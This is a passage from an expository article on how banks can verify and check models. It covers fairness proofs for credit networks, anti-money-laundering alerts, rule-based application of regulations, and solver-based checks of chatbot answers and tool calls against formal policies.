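A network can therefore violate a property overall and still be proved to satisfy it for much of the population. The earlier version of the credit model, which subtracts 0.05·g for women, declines both men and women if debt is at least 0.5, and approves both if income is at least 0.6 and debt is at most 0.4. Its decisions depend on sex only in a narrow strip near the approval boundary. Across the whole square, the bank approves a man exactly when his income exceeds his debt by at least 0.1 and his debt is at most 0.45. For a woman, the limits are 0.15 and 0.425. If applicants were spread evenly across the square, the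 bank would approve 30.4% of men and 27.1% of women, so the decision depends on sex for 3.3% of all possible combinations of income and debt.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) built *FairQuant*, which calculates the share of people for whom a network's decision is provably fair. It uses interval bounds and splits the inputs further where the bounds are too loose. They report that it was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools on four standard fairness datasets. For a bank, this share is more informative than a verdict of "violated", because it indicates whether the problem affects three applicants in a hundred or three in a million.

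Tools like these are most useful for attributes that a model is sometimes allowed to use, such as age, which US law permits in certain scoring systems. They don't detect when a postcode stands in for ethnicity.

US rules on such indirect effects have weakened. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, Regulation B dropped its "effects test" on 21 July 2026. Under that test, a policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group even if the lender never used the protected attribute. The law firm Husch Blackwell warns that lenders still face some risk because courts, not the CFPB, decide what the underlying statute means.

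### Money-laundering alerts

Banks have traditionally looked for money laundering with rules such as "flag any customer who makes three cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 in a week". Investigators then review each alert and decide whether to report the customer to the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. That is one report for every 25 alerts, so about 96% of the alerts may have been false alarms. (The true share could differ somewhat, because one report can cover several alerts.)

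False alerts are common partly because laundering is rare. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 customers launder money, and a rule catches 80 of them while flagging 2% of everyone else. The bank gets 80 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so 96% are false. For half of the alerts to be correct, the rule would have to flag only about one in 1,250 honest customers instead of one in 50.

Learned systems can use many more signals than explicit rules can, and their sellers report large gains. When Google Cloud launched its money-laundering product in 2023, it reported that HSBC had found two to four times as much suspicious activity with over 60% fewer alerts. If a bank had started with 4 correct alerts in 100, the same change would give it 8 to 16 correct alerts in 40. Between 60% and 80% of alerts would still be false, but investigators would spend far less time on them. These figures come from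 the vendor and its customer, so another bank shouldn't assume it will do as well.

Jullum and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning*, trained boosted trees on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, to predict which transactions the bank should report. Their model outperformed the bank's existing approach. They also found that it helped to train on alerts that investigators had investigated and dismissed, which many earlier systems had left out. But a model trained on past reports learns what investigators considered suspicious. It can't learn from laundering that nobody noticed, and accuracy figures based on the same records leave those cases out.

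A bank can prove that a rule will flag every customer who fits its pattern. Such a proof is useful for legal obligations with a fixed threshold, such as the US requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000. It is much less useful against criminals, who can learn the pattern and deposit $8,900 instead. A learned model can also have provable properties, such as monotonicity in the amount of cash, but no verifier can prove that it recognises laundering, because nobody has a formula that defines laundering. A bank can sensibly keep rules for the fixed thresholds and use a learned model to rank everything else.

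The people who need an explanation are also different. Banks generally may not tell customers about reports filed on them, so the reasons go to investigators and supervisors. An attribution can be enough here, because an investigator uses it as a starting point and then examines the transactions. Under the European Commission's draft, these systems are not high-risk unless the bank also uses them to assess creditworthiness. In the US, the 2026 guidance replaced a separate statement on money-laundering models. Learned systems now come under the general guidance, while simple fixed rules may fall outside it.

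### Applying a written regulation

A bank has to show its supervisor that it followed the text of a regulation. With the European regulation on close links, for example, a model trained on past cases might get nearly all of them right and still go wrong at the 20% threshold, where few cases lie. An explicit rule states the threshold exactly, and its proof for each case can cite the relevant paragraph. If the law changes the threshold to 25%, a programmer changes one number in the rule, whereas a learned model would need new examples that don't exist yet.

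Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) tested both approaches in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They wrote cases about sections of the US tax code and asked what followed from the law. A hand-written logic program solved the task completely, while the language models of the time did poorly. Current models are far better at reading law, so the size of that gap is out of date. But a correct answer from a language model still doesn't come with a proof that it follows from the statute.

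Writing the rules correctly takes care, because laws typically state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later. The programming language Catala follows this structure. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe in *Catala* how lawyers and programmers can work through a law together, with each piece of code next to the paragraph it implements. When they translated the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software. Some terms can't be translated this way. If a regulation requires "appropriate" controls, a person has to decide what is appropriate before a reasoner can apply the regulation.

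Large rule bases also take a lot of work to maintain. The computer maker Digital Equipment used an expert system called XCON to configure its customers' orders. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changes each working day, and each one could conflict with other rules. Banking regulations change more slowly than a catalogue of computer parts, so a bank's rules should need less editing. A learned model avoids this editing, but it has to be retrained on fresh data and verified again, and its owners may not notice when it starts to go wrong.

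The table compares the approaches for all three tasks.

| Approach | What the bank can prove | Reasons for a decision | Accuracy | Upkeep | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules or ontology | that a conclusion follows from the rules and facts; some general properties | a proof that cites rules and facts | high for written regulations; many false alarms for laundering | people edit the rules when laws or products change | a missing exception or a false fact |
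| Scorecard or additive model | ranges and monotonicity, almost instantly | points for each feature | often close to the best for credit | refit and review the curves | misses combinations of features |
| Monotone tree ensemble | monotonicity by construction; other properties with a verifier | attributions or sufficient reasons | usually strong on tables | retrain and monitor | abrupt changes at thresholds |
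| Small neural network | ranges, robustness and fairness, if the verifier finishes | attributions or sufficient reasons | similar to trees at best in most credit studies | retrain and verify again | strange behaviour in rare cases |
| Large transformer | mostly statistical bounds | written explanations that may not match the computation | strong on small tables and text | test again after each update | a fluent or confident wrong answer |

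## Using explicit rules to check what a learned model says

The bank's chatbot may tell a customer that they qualify for a loan when the bank's written policy rules it out. Exact verifiers can't handle the language model behind the chatbot, but a solver, such as the SMT solvers described earlier, can check each answer against a formal version of the policy before the customer sees it.

### From a written policy to a verdict

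The design has five steps:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical formulas and describes each variable in words, for example "debt: everything the applicant owes".
2. People who know the policy read the formulas, try them on test cases and correct them.
3. For each drafted answer, a language model translates the customer's circumstances into premises and the answer into a conclusion.
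4. The solver works out whether the policy and the premises together force the conclusion, contradict it or leave it open.
5. The system returns a verdict and the rules behind it.

Suppose the policy consists of the two rules equivalent to the credit model, so an applicant qualifies exactly when income exceeds debt by at least 0.1 and debt is at most 0.45. A customer with income 0.7 and debt 0.5 asks whether they qualify, and the draft answer is yes. Income exceeds debt by 0.2, which is enough, but debt is above 0.45. The solver proves the answer wrong, and the system returns "invalid" with the debt rule.

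Amazon sells a version of this design, which An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Applied to the bank's policy, its main verdicts would look like this:

| Customer's facts and drafted answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| income 0.7, debt 0.4: "you qualify" | valid | the policy forces this conclusion |
| income 0.7, debt 0.5: "you qualify" | invalid | the policy contradicts it |
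| income 0.7: "you qualify" | satisfiable | true if debt is 0.4, false if it is 0.5 |
| debt 1.2: "you don't qualify" | impossible | the policy model allows debts only between 0 and 1 |
| income 0.7, debt 0.4, car loan 0.1: "you qualify" | ambiguous | translations disagree on whether the debt includes the car loan |

The guarantee covers the logic but not the translation step. If that step records the customer's debt as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the solver correctly proves that someone with income 0.7 and debt 0.4 qualifies, and the system labels a wrong answer "valid".

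A mistake in translating the policy can do more damage, because it affects every later answer. For example, the translation may turn the policy into "if someone qualifies, their debt is at most 0.45" and a similar formula for income. Both formulas are true, but the solver can only use them to rule people out. It could never prove that anyone qualifies, so it would return "satisfiable" for every correct "yes".

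### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. The detailed measurements, also from the company, are less favorable.

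Amazon's researchers tested 563 question-answer pairs about written policies three times each, using policy formulas that no person had reviewed. They made many of the wrong answers by removing or changing a condition in a correct one. The table includes LINC, an earlier research system that also translates text into logic, and language models that judged the answers directly.

| Method | Correct answers accepted, out of 1,131 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 558 |
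|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three language-model judgements must agree | 366 | 30 |
| One language model with extended thinking | 622 | 49 |
| LINC | 75 | 1 |

The strictest version of Amazon's checks accepted only 15% of the correct answers. The paper reports soundness above 99%, but it defines soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong acceptances, so a program that accepted nothing would score 100%. The system isn't sound by the definition used for verifiers, since 10 of the 179 answers it accepted were wrong.

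Amazon's checks with a single translation did about as well as requiring three language models to agree without a solver. The gain came from requiring three translations to match, which cut wrong acceptances from 27 to 10 but also rejected almost half of the correct answers that had passed before.

The check's value depends on how the bank handles rejected answers. Suppose 95% of the chatbot's answers are correct and the acceptance rates above apply. Out of 1,000 answers, the check would accept about 142 correct ones and one wrong one, so the error rate would be about 0.6% among accepted answers, compared with 5% among all answers. It would also reject about 808 correct answers, which staff would have to review or the chatbot would have to rewrite.

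Revising rejected answers helps to some extent. When An and colleagues had a language model do this for real business policies using the solver's feedback, the share judged valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds, but the system that gave the feedback also judged the revisions. In a similar test on the original question set, two other automatic judges would have rejected about 26% and 43% of the answers that Amazon's checks accepted after up to ten rounds. Those judges make mistakes too, but the disagreement is large enough that a bank should have people check a sample of revised answers.

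Human review of the formulas also helps. For Ryanair's refund policy, the unreviewed formulas accepted 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After reviewers spent several hours correcting them, the formulas accepted 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The sample is small, and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while making corrections. Even if all 18 wrong answers had been new and randomly chosen, accepting none of them would only show that the rate of wrong acceptances was below about 15%.

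Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the policy itself. It states that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but lists the exceptions much later, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. The system then returned "impossible" for a passenger who had been denied boarding and cited the two conflicting rules, which made the fault easy to locate.

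A solver is most useful when several rules interact. In one of the company's examples, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't. This is wrong, because the senior could buy discounted credits first and get in for $35.34. The solver found this option, but two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, which looks right because the ordinary senior price is $35.75.

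AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that "valid" applies only to what the policy's variables can express. For example, a student's claim that a fake doctor's note lets them hand in homework late might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks also only report what they find, so the bank would have to write the program that stops a rejected answer from reaching the customer.

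### How well language models translate rules

Early attempts by other researchers often made answers worse. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, asked seven language models about nine claims under a simplified hospital insurance policy, with ten trials per model. When the models answered directly, they were right 78% to 88% of the time. When they first translated the policy and the claims into the logic language Prolog, six of the seven did worse, with 41% to 73% right. One model sometimes excluded a claim only if two exclusions both applied, such as an injury from firefighting and an age of 80 or more, although either one was enough.

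Those models are now old, and newer results are much better for some policies. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy once. A smaller model then extracted the facts from each question, and a solver produced the decision, so there was no model-written answer to check. They compared this with giving the smaller model the whole policy and asking it for the decision.

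| Policy | Questions | Correct when the model decides | Correct when the solver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 300 | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 300 | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 216 | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 300 | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The ranges cover four smaller models. On income tax, all four scored 31% with the solver, which suggests that the fault lay in the shared translation of the tax rules rather than in the reading of individual questions. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies have gaps.

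The comparison probably exaggerates the solver's advantage. When the models decided directly on the first three policies, their responses averaged only 25 to 67 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a tax calculation. The workplace conduct result tells us more about the method's limits. Those rules are simple, but applying them takes judgement, for example about whether a message is harassment. The language model has to make that judgement while extracting the facts, which leaves almost nothing for the solver to work out.

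*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) reports the largest test in insurance, which used real coverage decisions and data from Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. GPT-4.1 turned the relevant passages of seven health plans into if-then rules, and a rule engine applied them to decide whether each plan covered each of 814 medical procedures. The researchers compared the resulting 5,698 decisions with those of human reviewers.

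The rules agreed with the reviewers in 87% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed in 82% when it read the entire plan and answered directly, but in 92% when it received only the relevant passages, and two other models reached 94%. Finding the right passage therefore mattered more than having rules, and the best direct method made fewer than half as many errors as the rules. In 73.5% of the rules' errors, the rule applied left out the property that should have decided the case, and in the rest no rule applied.

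One advantage of the rules is that a reviewer can see which one applied. They are also cheap to run, though the size of the saving is unclear. In a table in the paper, 11,000 procedures cost $22 with rules and at least $4,840 with a language model, but the abstract reports a saving of 44%.

Vague policies cause problems even when no formal logic is involved. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested contract review against companies' internal policies. Adding a more explicit version of each rule raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, even though a language model still made the final decision. A bank might therefore get much of the benefit just by rewriting its policy more clearly.

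Repeating the translation can reveal unclear wording. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had models translate the same medical-device requirements several times and used a solver to test whether the versions meant the same thing, which exposed ambiguity where they differed. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence, because models can make the same mistake. *HyperLogic* (2026), which presents a set of reasoning puzzles, combined translations by two models with several audits and expert review, but warns that shared misreadings may remain.

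*Position* (2026) argues that the final check should always be a sound symbolic program, because a learned judge makes correctness probabilistic again. This works well in mathematics, where the statement to prove is often already formal. A policy in ordinary language must first be translated into formal rules by a learned model, so correctness is still probabilistic even if the solver is perfect.

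### Checking actions instead of sentences

The bank can avoid some of the translation by checking the chatbot's actions. A chatbot that can approve loans does so through a tool call, a structured request to another program. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed call against a reviewed policy, trusted data and the history of earlier actions, using a procedure proved correct in Lean. For a loan approval, the check could read the applicant's income and debt from the bank's records, so no model would need to extract them from the conversation. The guarantee still depends on the formal policy and the records being right, and it doesn't cover what the chatbot tells the customer.

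Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that AWS has announced a similar product called Greenlight. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said it proves that agents can't break a specified rule. But Greenlight drafts the rules from company documents and infers others from agents' past behavior. If an agent had routinely approved loans without checking debt, an inferred rule might allow that. Mzekandaba gives no error rates for drafting or inferring rules, so the claim of mathematical certainty should be read as applying only if the rules are right.

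### Giving the model rules and evidence in advance

Some systems put formal rules into the language model's instructions and don't check the answer afterwards. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) does this for questions about companies' financial reports. The full system, which could also use a calculator and run code, got 94.7% right, and the rules accounted for 4.3 percentage points of that. The model can ignore the rules, even though the name stands for "Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence".

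An ontology can instead guide the search for evidence. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, tested this on 145 questions about company filings from the FinanceBench benchmark. The system stores evidence in a graph that links each item to its company, filing and page, and the language model answers from the retrieved items.

The model answered 4.1% of the questions correctly without any documents and 10% to 12% with every search method. The ontology-based system scored 0.7 percentage points below a plain keyword search, a difference of about one question. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because keyword matching still had the largest weight in choosing the evidence.

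The system did improve traceability, scoring 0.515 on a measure of whether answers cited the right sources, against about 0.46 for keyword search. It never retrieved evidence about the wrong company, while 17% to 20% of the items retrieved by the two text-based searches were about another company. A graph without the ontology also avoided that mistake, so this advantage comes from linking evidence to companies. At best, about 12% of the answers were correct, so an auditor would mostly be tracing the sources of wrong answers.

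In the final step of OntoKG-EQ, built by Nasir and colleagues, fixed queries find the result and a program fills in the explanation, without a language model. The researchers used the same ontology, queries and rules for stock-market data from Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia. On 26 constructed cases, their audit agreed with an independent implementation in all 78 comparisons. These tests check whether the evidence supports a result, not whether a language model gives better answers. The market data were demonstration values, and nobody has yet tested whether the evidence helps human auditors find mistakes.

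A rule check on the graph can't replace this kind of audit. Quipu, a system Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, rejects any update that breaks a declared rule and returns the reason so a language model can try again. It could reject a loan record that lacks a borrower but would accept one with the wrong borrower.

### Building the rule into the output

For some rules, the bank can make a violation impossible. Let s be the score from any credit network, however complicated, and add a final layer that computes

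s* = min(s, x1 − x2, 0.55 − x2).

The bank approves an applicant when s* is at least 0.1. All three numbers must then be at least 0.1, so income exceeds debt by at least 0.1 and debt is at most 0.45. For the applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.5, the third number is 0.05, so the bank declines them whatever the network's score is. This holds for all possible weights, including those after retraining, and needs no verifier. (Rounding can still matter for someone exactly at a limit.)

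The layer can only turn approvals into refusals, so it wouldn't have helped the applicant with income 1 and debt 0.3. The retrained credit model declined that applicant even though the bank had promised to approve everyone with income of at least 0.6 and debt of at most 0.3. To keep that promise, the bank could raise the score to at least 0.1 for everyone in the promised range. But the retrained model would then approve this applicant and decline one with the same income but debt of 0.301. Forcing one property can break another, such as local robustness, by creating abrupt changes.

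Such layers also affect training. When the debt limit determines the output, a small change in the network's weights doesn't change that output, so the network learns nothing from that applicant. This is harmless if the limit stays in place, but if the bank later relaxes it, the network's own scores for such applicants may be meaningless. Networks that are monotone by design build in a different kind of rule, which relates pairs of applicants.

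Language models allow something similar. Before the model picks its next token, a program can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero. If the model has to begin with either "approve" or "decline", and the debt in the bank's records is above 0.45, the program can block "approve". The decision then always complies with the limit. But if the model had given "approve" a probability of 95%, it now writes "decline" and may go on to give reasons for approval.

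This method suits numerical limits, fixed formats and choices from a short list, where a program can immediately check whether an output is allowed. It doesn't work for a rule such as "never promise a loan", because a promise can be worded in any number of ways. For such a rule, the bank can check each answer with a solver or bound the probability of a bad answer to a given prompt, but both depend on recognising a promise in ordinary language.

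When a customer asks how a written policy applies to them, a solver-based check makes sense if staff can handle the answers it rejects. In a test of *Finbot* (2026), a system for questions about payments, on 30 new cases, the checks blocked 16 of 29 correct first drafts and let no wrong answers through. The system could quote the relevant policy passage instead, so a blocked draft didn't always leave the customer without an answer.

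Rules can make the loan decision, and a program can insert the result into a prepared sentence such as "You don't qualify because your debt is above the limit", so the bank doesn't need a model to draft the answer. If the facts have to come from a conversation, the customer can confirm them first. In *Finbot*'s tests, acting on the system's best guess would have picked the wrong payment record in 21% to 26% of cases, depending on the language model. Asking the customer to confirm the record cut this to between 2% and 4%. A loan customer who sees "debt: 0.4" could likewise correct it to 0.5 before the solver runs.
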